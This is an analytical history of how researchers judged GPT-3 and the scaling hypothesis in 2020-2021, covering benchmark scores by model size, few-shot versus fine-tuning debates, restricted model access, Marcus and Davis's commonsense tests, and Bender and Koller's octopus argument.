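A reader who wanted one system for many tasks would have compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 and seen higher scores. Without examples, the score rose from 55 to 81.5 on CoQA and from 4 to 14.6 per cent on Natural Questions. With examples, GPT-3 reached 29.9 per cent on Natural Questions. It also translated text, did arithmetic and wrote news stories with the same parameters, whereas BERT needed a separate copy for every task.

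The second comparison impressed many people who weren't focused on leaderboards. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that participants in the discussion it summarizes found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from enlarging the model and its training data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey of the field, calls GPT-3's ability to do tasks from few or no examples "surprising behavior" and notes that it was mostly absent in GPT-2. It also lists SuperGLUE among the tests on which fine-tuned systems remained ahead.

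Iyyer (2020) presented both sides in *GPT-3 and the future of language modeling*, slides for an advanced course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The slides introduced prompting as an alternative to fine-tuning. Iyyer followed the translation results with the comment "Improvements haven't plateaued!" but later noted that GPT-3 struggles on harder reading tests. Iyyer then asked whether researchers should drop everything to train bigger models, and answered with Bender and Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning.

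### Why was nostalgebraist disappointed?

nostalgebraist wrote "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" within days of the paper's release, as an enthusiastic user of GPT-2. To him, GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance, because it showed how much a transformer could gain from size when few people knew. By 2020 everyone knew. GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2", and Megatron-LM, T5 or Turing-NLG had as good a claim to the name.

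nostalgebraist also thought that Brown and colleagues had tested the wrong things. They had put most of their effort into standard benchmarks, where GPT-3 did "okay with its dominant hand tied behind its back", and little into testing whether it could learn something new from a prompt. In one experiment that bore on this question, they defined an invented word, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. It gave a plausible answer every time, but they printed only five of its answers and calculated no score. He could not understand why they had given such a result so little attention.

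The benchmark results did not persuade him that few-shot prompting had much of a future. In his own work, he got better results by spending a few days preparing labelled data than he could get without it. Finding a good prompt also took time, and prompting usually gave worse results from a far more expensive model. For a tool that people would use, he wrote, "I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred."

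His argument about general intelligence rested on the graphs of score against model size. He thought that on many tasks, including WiC, ReCoRD and most of the reading tests, the few-shot curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well below the scores of fine-tuned systems. On others, including BoolQ, the scores were too erratic to show a trend. He granted that the curves for translation, COPA and some other tasks were more encouraging, but he saw no general trend towards human performance. He concluded that transformers could contribute to AGI only if researchers found a better way to draw on the knowledge stored in them.

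### Had OpenAI confirmed a risky prediction?

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying on LessWrong, accepted most of the facts but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the GPT-2 researchers had predicted that larger versions of the same design would become more impressive and more general, and that the GPT-3 paper had confirmed this. To him, the lack of a new idea was the interesting part because it meant size had been enough.

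A confirmed prediction should have a larger effect on readers who had doubted it. One commenter on the post knew about the earlier models but still suspected that some hidden obstacle would stop the gains. After the GPT-3 results, this commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from perhaps 60 to 90 per cent, a sixfold increase in the odds. Their confidence that transformative AI was less than five years away rose only from about 20 to 30 per cent. nostalgebraist had already expected the trend to continue, so the same results changed his view much less.

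Another commenter, dxu, asked him what he would have predicted for a model of this size. He said he would have expected steady gains, with fine-tuning still well ahead on most tasks. dxu objected that this was hardly more than saying that trends continue, and that a critic with no exact forecast could call any result unsurprising. The objection was fair, but it also applied to enthusiasts, since the prediction that Kokotajlo praised had not specified which abilities would appear or at what size.

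dxu also read the graphs differently. On several tasks, including BoolQ, RTE and arithmetic, performance had stayed poor or uneven until some size and then improved sharply. A flat curve might therefore mean only that the models were still too small. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw noise.

*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) lists GPT-3's few-shot scores by model size, which can be used to check both readings. The scores are for practice questions, so the last row differs slightly from the official test scores.

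| Parameters | WiC | ReCoRD | BoolQ | RTE | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 49.8 | 69.8 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 53.0 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 50.9 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 51.6 | 86.6 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 53.1 | 87.9 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 51.1 | 88.9 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 55.3 | 89.0 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

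The two curves that nostalgebraist called flat were flat for different reasons. GPT-3 scored close to chance on WiC at every size, whereas on ReCoRD it had little left to gain, since the best fine-tuned system scored only 92.5. BoolQ fits dxu's description, with three nearly equal scores followed by a 7-point rise. But the largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next one, while the three before it roughly double in size at each step, so a steady trend would also produce a larger rise over the final gap.

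The average score kept rising with model size, but more slowly at the end. It gained about 8 points per tenfold increase in size up to 13 billion parameters, and less than 6 after that. RTE and arithmetic scores did rise faster at the end, which is the best evidence for dxu's view. Only one model had more than 13 billion parameters, so nobody could tell from the graphs which tasks would improve next.

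### Did GPT-3 learn from the examples?

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that the model might be learning a task from the examples in its prompt or only recognising one it had met in training, and that the answer probably varied between tasks. They thought its ability to translate must come from training, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn French from. The paper's title, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, is less careful, because it suggests that the model learns new tasks from its prompt.

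nostalgebraist pressed the same point about arithmetic, for which each prompt contained 50 solved problems. Anyone who can add does not need 50 examples to see that the task is addition, and the fiftieth can hardly convey anything that the forty-ninth did not. If GPT-3 was using arithmetic it had learned from text, the examples were reminding it what to do rather than teaching it.

The best evidence that GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt came from tests with scrambled words. In one test, it had to recover a word from a string with a stray symbol or space between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. Such strings are unlikely to be common in ordinary text, so Brown and colleagues inferred that the model was learning the task as it read the prompt.

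Even in this result, the examples may have helped mainly by showing what the instruction meant. All five scrambling tests used the instruction "unscramble the letters into a word", which is misleading when the letters are already in order. The examples also didn't help with every task of this kind, as GPT-3 could almost never read a word backwards, however many examples it had.

### A fine-tuned rival with 223 million parameters

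Four months after the GPT-3 paper, Schick and Schütze matched GPT-3's SuperGLUE score with a model about one eight-hundredth of its size. They used ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million parameters, and 32 labelled examples per task. Training took several hours on a single graphics processor.

Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), combines a prompt with fine-tuning. For RTE, it joins the two sentences into a passage with a masked word between them. The model should fill in "yes" if one sentence follows from the other. ALBERT had already learned to fill in masked words, so fine-tuning could build on that skill. The researchers wrote several such patterns for most tasks and fine-tuned three copies of the model on each. The copies then labelled up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and the researchers trained a final model on those labels. In a variant called iPET, the copies went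 through several rounds of labelling and retraining.

On the official test, PET averaged 74.0, iPET 75.4 and GPT-3 71.8. The patterns were essential, and on three of the tasks PET averaged 66.6 on practice questions, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 32 examples reached only 43.0. A BERT-style model could therefore learn from very few examples, though this had not been apparent with the usual way of fine-tuning.

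The averages made the comparison look more even than it was. PET changed the model's parameters and produced a separate system for each task, whereas GPT-3 used one set of parameters throughout. PET also used unlabelled examples, although on those three tasks the researchers did slightly better without them by keeping all the fine-tuned copies. The average on the three tasks varied between 63.2 and 68.0 depending on which 32 examples were used. PET worked by choosing among possible answers, and Schick and Schütze left open whether it would work for tasks that require writing, where GPT-3's lead was harder to match.

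Their results also make it unlikely that GPT-3's worst score, on WiC, was due only to its reading from left to right. PET and iPET used ALBERT, which can use the words on both sides of a blank, but they scored 50.7 and 49.3 on WiC, no better than GPT-3. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post later reported that someone had closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC just by rewriting the prompt, which suggests that Brown and colleagues had underestimated what it could do.

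Schick and Schütze had made a good case for using a small model to practitioners with a classification task, but they had not shown that size was unimportant. A GPT-3 model of roughly ALBERT's size, with 350 million parameters, averaged only 56.2 on the practice questions, so prompting gained a great deal from scale. Nobody had published a comparable fine-tuned version of the full GPT-3, so readers could not tell how much PET would have gained from a larger model.

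### Did scale add abilities or make them more reliable?

In November 2021, nostalgebraist published a fuller argument as an unfinished draft, *larger language models may disappoint you*, most of it written that July. He thought enthusiasts were too impressed by scaling and many of their opponents were not paying attention. He agreed with the enthusiasts that loss would keep falling, and that a model able to predict every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities, but he doubted that models were becoming more intelligent fast enough for this to matter.

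He thought most of the advance had come with the smallest transformers, such as the smaller BERT and the smallest GPT-2. In his view, larger models mainly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have, succeeding more often and writing for longer before going wrong. He argued that a model's loss is highest where it predicts worst, so training pushes it to become passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. A large model should therefore have few abilities that a small one lacks entirely.

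nostalgebraist argued that few-shot scores could not settle the matter because they mix two skills. A larger model may score higher because it does the task better, or because it is better at guessing which task the prompt's writer has in mind. A language model predicts how a text will continue, so if the writer seems likely to make a mistake, the best prediction includes the mistake. nostalgebraist compared a fair test to putting food at the end of a maze, which gives an animal a reason to use whatever ability it has. Fine-tuning does something similar by rewarding the right answer directly.

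He then wrote that GPT-3's near-tie with BERT meant either that GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores could show, or that 500 times as many parameters had added very little. He wrote that nobody knew which, but corrected himself before publication. By March 2021, another team had used P-tuning, which trains the prompt itself, to make GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. Handwritten prompts had evidently failed to bring out some of the smaller GPT models' abilities, though he knew of no such result for GPT-3.

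He also made a correction about sudden improvements, because his claim that scale brings only gradual gains had begun to look too strong. In July he had known of only one sudden improvement, in arithmetic. By November he had learned that the organisers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had shown early results for four tasks. Performance improved smoothly with model size on two of them and abruptly at around 100 billion parameters on the other two.

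The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one is also less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and every step must be right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task correctly about 12 per cent of the time, and one that reaches 99 per cent will succeed about 82 per cent of the time. This improvement would look modest to someone measuring single steps, but it would make the model useful to someone who needed the whole task done. Multi-digit addition is a small example, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

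### How did opinion change by the end of 2020?

Gwern later described the change as a complete reversal. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 for the second anniversary of the GPT-3 paper, he recalled that it had appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains. He called nostalgebraist's verdict "the consensus". In December 2020, half a year after publication, the paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. By then, according to Gwern, researchers were rushing to explain that they had predicted it all along.

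Gwern was a committed supporter of scaling and had argued against nostalgebraist's post, so his account is a partisan's recollection. He cited the post as evidence of the consensus but gave no count of opinions. Reactions on LessWrong don't fit his description well. The reply praising OpenAI's prediction received the most votes, and a commenter noticed that nostalgebraist's post had attracted unusually many downvotes. nostalgebraist had taken such a critical tone because he expected hype and wanted to head it off. But LessWrong's users were more interested in AGI than most researchers were, and academics may well have been more dismissive.

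Gwern also unfairly suggested that researchers who found the result obvious had only thought so in hindsight. In May 2020, nostalgebraist had already called it an expected extension of GPT-2. He reviewed that post after his 2021 essay and stood by most of it, but withdrew his claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper anyone could imagine. He wrote that it had been worth finding out what happened at that size, even if the answer was nothing especially new. He also admitted that he had never expected anyone to use few-shot prompting in practice, and that OpenAI had surprised him by selling access to the model on that basis.

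The award is weak evidence that the benchmark tables alone had changed anyone's mind. The published scores were the same in December as in May, but by December some researchers had used GPT-3 or seen much more of its writing.

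## How did limited access to models and results affect researchers' judgements?

Anyone who doubted a claim about BERT could download the model and test it. Few people could do that with GPT-3, because OpenAI ran it on its own computers and chose who could use it. DeepMind did not announce its largest language model until about a year after training it. Outsiders had to judge such models from published scores, samples that other people had picked, or a few tests that they could not easily repeat.

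### The staged release of GPT-2

The restrictions began with GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes but released only the smallest, without the training data or training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce large amounts of deceptive, biased or abusive text. Its researchers called the decision an experiment and said they weren't sure it was right. They knew that other groups could build a similar model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the risks.

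Outsiders could judge the full GPT-2 model only from what OpenAI published. OpenAI's researchers had chosen the samples in the announcement by hand, though they thought these were fairly representative. They estimated that the model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit, and less often on technical ones.

GPT-2's best-known sample is a news story about unicorns that speak English. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, examined it in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He noticed that GPT-2 named the animals after their distinctive horn and then gave them four horns. He also suspected that such an odd prompt would make nonsense harder to spot. For comparison, he linked to a page of unselected output, but Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, told him it was the wrong page. Zhang corrected the article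 and accepted that the real unselected samples were much closer to the selected ones. If he had been able to run the model, he could have generated unselected samples himself.

Zhang also complained that nobody could tell whether GPT-2 was better than BERT. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned GPT-2, so it had no scores on the usual tests to compare with BERT's, and outsiders couldn't produce any without the full model. He thought publishing the model would let researchers check the results and would also warn the public, just as knowing about Photoshop makes people suspicious of photographs.

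Others disagreed about the decision or how OpenAI had handled it. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing up the hints. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI had been wrong. The Gradient also published a defence of OpenAI, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

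OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May and another in August, and gave selected partners the full model to study. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that this made withholding the model pointless. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version.

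The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 lasted less than nine months, and the model was publicly available for half a year before the GPT-3 paper appeared. The delay may have distorted first impressions like Zhang's, but it can't explain what researchers thought of GPT-2 in 2020.

### A waiting list for GPT-3

Two weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI began offering the model through an API, a service that lets people send prompts to OpenAI's computers and receive replies. In its June 2020 announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Sales would help pay for research. Large models were so expensive to run that few organisations could have used a downloaded copy. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the service, but could not take back a published model.

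The API began as a private beta, a trial for invited users. By September, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme but was admitting very few at first. It gave priority to research on fairness and representation, which did little to help researchers who wanted to test whether GPT-3 could reason. OpenAI advertised that customers could train its models on their own examples, but early users found that they couldn't yet do this with GPT-3. Even academics with access therefore couldn't fine-tune the model, which was their field's preferred way of measuring one.

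On 22 September 2020, Microsoft announced that it had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which it planned to use in its own products. OpenAI said that everyone using the API could continue as before. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on its platform, and more than 300 applications used the model. Many people could also try GPT-3 through these applications. In November, OpenAI ended the API waiting list in the countries it supported, which it said better safeguards had made possible.

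EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that formed in 2020, built models that anyone could download. In March 2021 it released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and in June it released GPT-J, with 6 billion. Researchers could inspect these models, retrain them and rerun old experiments on them. But GPT-J was about one thirtieth the size of GPT-3, and in OpenAI's tests, models of that size were much worse at arithmetic than GPT-3. Someone who had only GPT-J could study prompting but might miss abilities the largest model had gained.

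| Date | Model | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | The smallest version, with 124 million parameters |
| May 2019 | GPT-2 | A version with 355 million |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 | A version with 774 million |
| November 2019 | GPT-2 | The full model, with 1.5 billion |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | The API, by invitation |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | Models with up to 2.7 billion parameters |
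| June 2021 | GPT-J | A model with 6 billion parameters |
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | The API, without a waiting list in supported countries |
| December 2021 | Gopher | Published results, but not the model |

### What did outsiders not know about DeepMind?

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, 60 per cent more than GPT-3. According to an appendix on energy use, DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It announced the model on 8 December 2021, in a post by Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), *Language modelling at scale*. For about a year, DeepMind therefore had a larger model of GPT-3's general kind than anyone outside knew about. Its researchers probably spent part of that year testing Gopher, since they reported results for 152 tasks.

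Outsiders had meanwhile drawn conclusions from DeepMind's silence. In the 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis, Gwern argued that DeepMind and Google Brain did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did, partly because months after GPT-3 nobody had published another model even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, excluding mixture-of-experts models. The inference was reasonable at the time, and DeepMind may not yet have started training Gopher. But anyone who relied on it in 2021 would have been wrong about what DeepMind was doing. Gwern could still have been right about what its researchers believed, because a laboratory can train a very large model without expecting scale alone to produce general intelligence.

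The delay in publishing also made progress look slower. The Gopher paper appeared more than eighteen months after the GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind had finished training Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Forecasters who measured progress by publication dates would have placed Gopher a year too late. Some of them noticed the training date when the paper came out and began to argue about whether it showed a sudden jump in efficiency.

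### How did Marcus and Davis test GPT-3 without access?

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had criticised GPT-2, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review on 22 August 2020. They doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards AGI. They had repeatedly asked OpenAI for research access, but OpenAI put them off indefinitely while, they said, making the model widely available to the media. They called this "a serious breach of scientific ethics". Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis said this limited them to a few examples and that they might have missed more serious problems.

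The article gives six examples of failures, one for each kind of weakness. In the best-known example, the prompt describes someone with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, its solution for getting a wide table through a doorway was to saw the door in half. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about the world those words describe.

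Marcus and Davis's full results looked less one-sided than the magazine article. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests, of which they judged 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. In one success, from the same group as the cranberry juice failure, the person added bleach instead of grape juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with them in hospital. The magazine article links to this list but does not give the counts.

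Marcus and Davis wrote on the results page that they had designed their prompts to be difficult for current systems and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of how many they dropped. They called their counts "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

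Critics thought that this selection made the individual failures misleading too. AI Dungeon was also a poor substitute for GPT-3. Its developers had fine-tuned their model on adventure stories, and reportedly used GPT-2 for the first reply to a custom prompt to stop people from using the game to get around the limits on access to GPT-3. If the game had behaved just like GPT-3, almost all the selected prompts should have produced failures, but nearly half produced successes.

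Marcus and Davis's grading was also open to dispute. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, which they marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt was already absurd, and a program that predicts text can be expected to continue an absurd story absurdly. Some of the failures may therefore show only that GPT-3 matched the kind of story it was given.

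Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reword the prompts, and gave an example themselves. When they introduced the cranberry juice story as a question about dangerous mixtures, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the possible answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong argument against trusting GPT-3 with medical advice, but a weaker one that it lacked the relevant knowledge. The correct answer is also weak evidence that it had the knowledge, because a random guess between two answers would be right half the time.

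Their claim about scaling needed different evidence. They wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", although the number of parameters, not the amount of data, had grown a hundredfold. To support the claim, they could have run the same prompts through GPT-2 and compared the results. OpenAI's refusal did not prevent this, because the full GPT-2 had been free to download for nine months.

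### How can a small or selected sample mislead?

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30 per cent of the time. If testers each run five independent trials, about 17 per cent of them (0.7⁵), or roughly one in six, would see only failures and might conclude that the model couldn't do the task at all. The rest would see at least one right answer, and any of them could post it online as proof that the model had mastered the task.

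Repeating a test doesn't help if the attempts aren't independent. GPT-3's users could choose a "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so it keeps giving the same reply. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that it could then repeat a wrong answer for ever, even if generating several varied replies and ranking them would almost always find the right one. Another commenter replied that most people didn't have access to the API, which offered this ranking. Marcus and Davis mostly ran each prompt once at zero and once at 0.7, so they learned little about how often GPT-3 would succeed on each.

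Dropping successes causes a different problem, which a larger sample doesn't fix. Suppose a tester writes 200 prompts, of which a model would answer 160 correctly. The tester first tries them on a related product, drops the 150 that it answers well, and gives the model only the other 50. Because the two systems are similar, the model would have answered most of the dropped prompts correctly too.

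| Prompts | Number | Model right | Model wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 150 | 140 | 10 | 7% |
| Kept | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |

A tester who drops enough of the prompts that a model handles correctly could report a failure rate of 60 per cent for a model that fails on 20 per cent of the original prompts. With a record of the dropped prompts, another researcher could run them and correct the figure. Marcus and Davis had no such record, so nobody can say how far their selection raised the 45 per cent failure rate they found. Better access would have let them test the model without AI Dungeon and run more trials, although they would still have had to decide which prompts to include.

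### What did people find when they used GPT-3 themselves?

Several academics who got early access told Quanta Magazine that using GPT-3 had shaken them. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, recalled planning to expose it as a "party trick" by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail. After repeated attempts, he had to admit to his group that it was much more than a party trick. Marcus and Davis had also set out to find failures, but Potts could respond to each answer with a new question because someone in his group had access.

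Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on problems from his recent doctoral students' dissertations. He remembered realising that he could perhaps reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and described the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Some readers were disappointed that GPT-3 scored below fine-tuned systems, but Callison-Burch was thinking about how much work each result required, which a leaderboard doesn't measure.

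Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines and is now at Stanford, remembered GPT-3 as "still broken", with a lot of noise in the everyday knowledge it produced. But she estimated that roughly two-thirds of that knowledge was good, compared with almost none of GPT-2's. Nazneen Rajani, who now runs an AI company, recalled that GPT-3 answered no when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Even so, she was amazed that she could teach it a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language.

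The researchers gave these interviews in 2025, long after ChatGPT had made it embarrassing to have dismissed GPT-3. People also remember changing their minds better than they remember uneventful experiences. And Quanta chose whom to interview, so the accounts can't show how often access changed someone's opinion. They do show that it sometimes did, and that people who used the model noticed things that were easy to miss in the paper's tables, such as how quickly they could set up a new task.

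### Was research on GPT-3 product testing?

Even researchers with access disagreed about whether to publish work on GPT-3. Julian Michael recalled that people called such work "API science". Its critics said that experiments on a commercial product weren't science because other researchers couldn't reproduce them. Its defenders replied that researchers had to study the most advanced systems, and that commercial products were the ones available. According to Samuel Bowman, researchers in the field disapproved for a while of papers mainly about GPT-3, a private system that they had to pay to use.

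Anna Rogers, who had worked on BERT, considered making another benchmark but stopped seeing the point. She could learn something about GPT-3 by testing whether it could continue certain strings of text, but she didn't consider this a machine learning research question and called it "product testing for free". Her objection would apply even if everyone had access to the API, because a researcher who wants to know why a model succeeds has to vary its training data or design, and API customers could do neither.

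The model behind the API could also change. In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI told customers it was "constantly upgrading" its technology, which helped people building products but made experiments harder to repeat. By November 2021, it also offered a series of models that it had adapted to follow instructions better. A researcher who got a different answer from the one in an earlier paper might be using a different model, or might have received a different random reply from the same model.

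Outsiders could easily misread changes in a model's answers. In March 2022, one critic retried questions that GPT-3 had answered absurdly in January and got sensible replies. He concluded that OpenAI was paying contractors to correct the model's answers by hand. OpenAI had used contractors' examples to fine-tune a newer version, but it denied that anyone edited the replies, and the critic accepted that he was wrong. With a fixed copy of each version, he could have run the same questions many times and compared the results.

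An academic could therefore have good professional reasons not to work with GPT-3, regardless of what they expected from larger models. But if many academics avoided it, the field's most careful testers would have learned the least about the model most important to the debate over scaling.

### Does lack of access explain the scepticism?

Several people believed in scaling before they could use the models. Scott Alexander wrote about GPT-2 when OpenAI had released only its smallest version, Daniel Kokotajlo relied on the published GPT-3 results, and Bowman recalled being persuaded by leaderboards. This suggests that lack of access was not the main reason for doubt.

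Researchers also ignored newer models that they could have used. The analysis papers that Bowman sampled in 2021 all studied older models. OpenAI's restrictions explain the absence of GPT-3, but Google had let anyone download T5 since October 2019, including small versions that ran on modest hardware. Habit and convenience must account for part of the delay in adopting newer models.

The models that were openly available may even have encouraged some of the doubts. The largest model most academics could prompt themselves in 2020 was GPT-2, which was poor at many of the tasks that impressed GPT-3's users. T5 was larger, but its developers had built it for fine-tuning, so its scores were little help in judging what a model could do from a prompt alone. Someone who tried both could easily have underestimated what GPT-3 could do with a few examples.

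Not all of the people with the most access became enthusiasts. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, wrote that scaling up pure prediction would probably reach its limits. Summers-Stay, who had run the prompts for Marcus and Davis, compared the model to an improvising actor who stays in character and fakes whatever they don't know. OpenAI also didn't give out access at random, and people who were already excited about GPT-3 were more likely to seek it out, so comparing users with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of using it.

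Marcus and Davis are a better test case, because they eventually got access. In June 2022 they ran 80 of their old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 (Davis and Marcus, 2022, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*). They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, so the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent. They acknowledged that the new version wandered off the subject less and made subtler mistakes, but they remained sceptical. They marked strictly, failing one reply about soup that they considered fine except that it suggested asking for a fork.

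Davis and Marcus ran the tests partly in answer to Alexander, who had retried six of the failures from their magazine article and found that GPT-3 now got four right. They objected that retesting only past failures can reveal improvements but never deterioration. For example, GPT-3 correctly worked out in 2020 how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, but got the answer wrong in 2022. The objection is sound, though it also counts against their own decision in 2020 to keep only the prompts that AI Dungeon had failed.

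People could learn how capable GPT-3 was by using it, but not how much a larger model would add. nostalgebraist accepted that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, but doubted further gains in a 2021 essay. He wrote most of it in July, when DeepMind had had Gopher for about seven months. Rae and colleagues published their results in December, and these gave both sides some support. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Greater size had helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics.

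## Were there arguments that predicting text could never produce general intelligence?

Gopher's scores showed how much a larger model had improved on particular tasks, but they could not refute the view that predicting text was the wrong kind of training at any size. Several people argued for something like this view between 2019 and 2021, though few of them were writing about AGI. Some were asking whether a program could understand language, and others how to measure intelligence, so using their arguments against the strong scaling hypothesis usually required a further premise linking them to AGI.

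### Can a program learn meaning from text alone?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University made the best-known argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intents it can evoke. An intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. "Open the window!" is about an actual window, so its meaning depends on something outside language.

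Bender and Koller argued that meaning links expressions to something outside language. Because a language model's training data consists only of expressions, they concluded that the model can't learn that link, however much text it is trained on.

They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus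 can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller thought that A had supplied most of the meaning in the conversation. People assume that whoever writes English means something by it, so A found a meaning in the octopus's praise that the octopus had not intended.

They thought language models might become important parts of a system that does understand language, and they excluded from their argument models that also learn from labelled examples or from text paired with images. Their argument becomes one against AGI only if one also assumes that general intelligence requires meaning in their sense and that developers will keep training models on text alone.

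### What does the argument predict?

Bowman found the argument convincing if meaning is a relation between language and an external reality. But he pointed out that it leads to no predictions about tasks done entirely in text. A translation program that had learned a detailed model of the world from text and consulted it for every sentence would still be translating without meaning by Bender and Koller's definition, however good its translations were.

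Bowman found several papers that had cited the argument for more than this. One used it as evidence that fine-tuned models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in their data. Another used it to justify a new technique for training language models, but the model would still learn only from text, so the argument would still apply to it.

However, Bender and Koller had gone beyond the definition themselves. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it can't connect what it writes to the world. This prediction about behaviour matters much more to the debate over scaling than the definition does. The octopus story makes it plausible only to readers who share the intuition that even an extremely intelligent octopus could not work out enough from the messages.

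In an appendix, Bender and Koller put the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in the octopus's place. One of its replies advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. GPT-2 also failed in all five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, a sum they argued was beyond any pure language model. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition right when its prompt included examples.

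Bender and Koller suggested that a cue such as "tl;dr" might count as a signal that goes beyond pure form, and they could have defended their argument by saying the same of worked examples. But if a few lines of text can supply what a model lacks, the model lacks much less than the octopus story implies.

### How much contact with the world would the octopus need?

Julian Michael, who co-wrote the SuperGLUE paper, analyzed the debate at length in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He thought the tests on GPT-2 were unfair. OpenAI had trained the model to continue web text plausibly, and plausible text is often false or unhelpful. People may well write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", because nobody needs to be told that pigs walk. A model could therefore have learned a fact and still not produce it when prompted.

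Gwern had tried some of the same prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and gave reasonable advice about the bear. The advice did not impress Michael, because Gwern had needed to engineer the prompt carefully and GPT-3's training text almost certainly contained advice on dealing with wildlife. Bender and Koller had wanted a situation that was new to the octopus.

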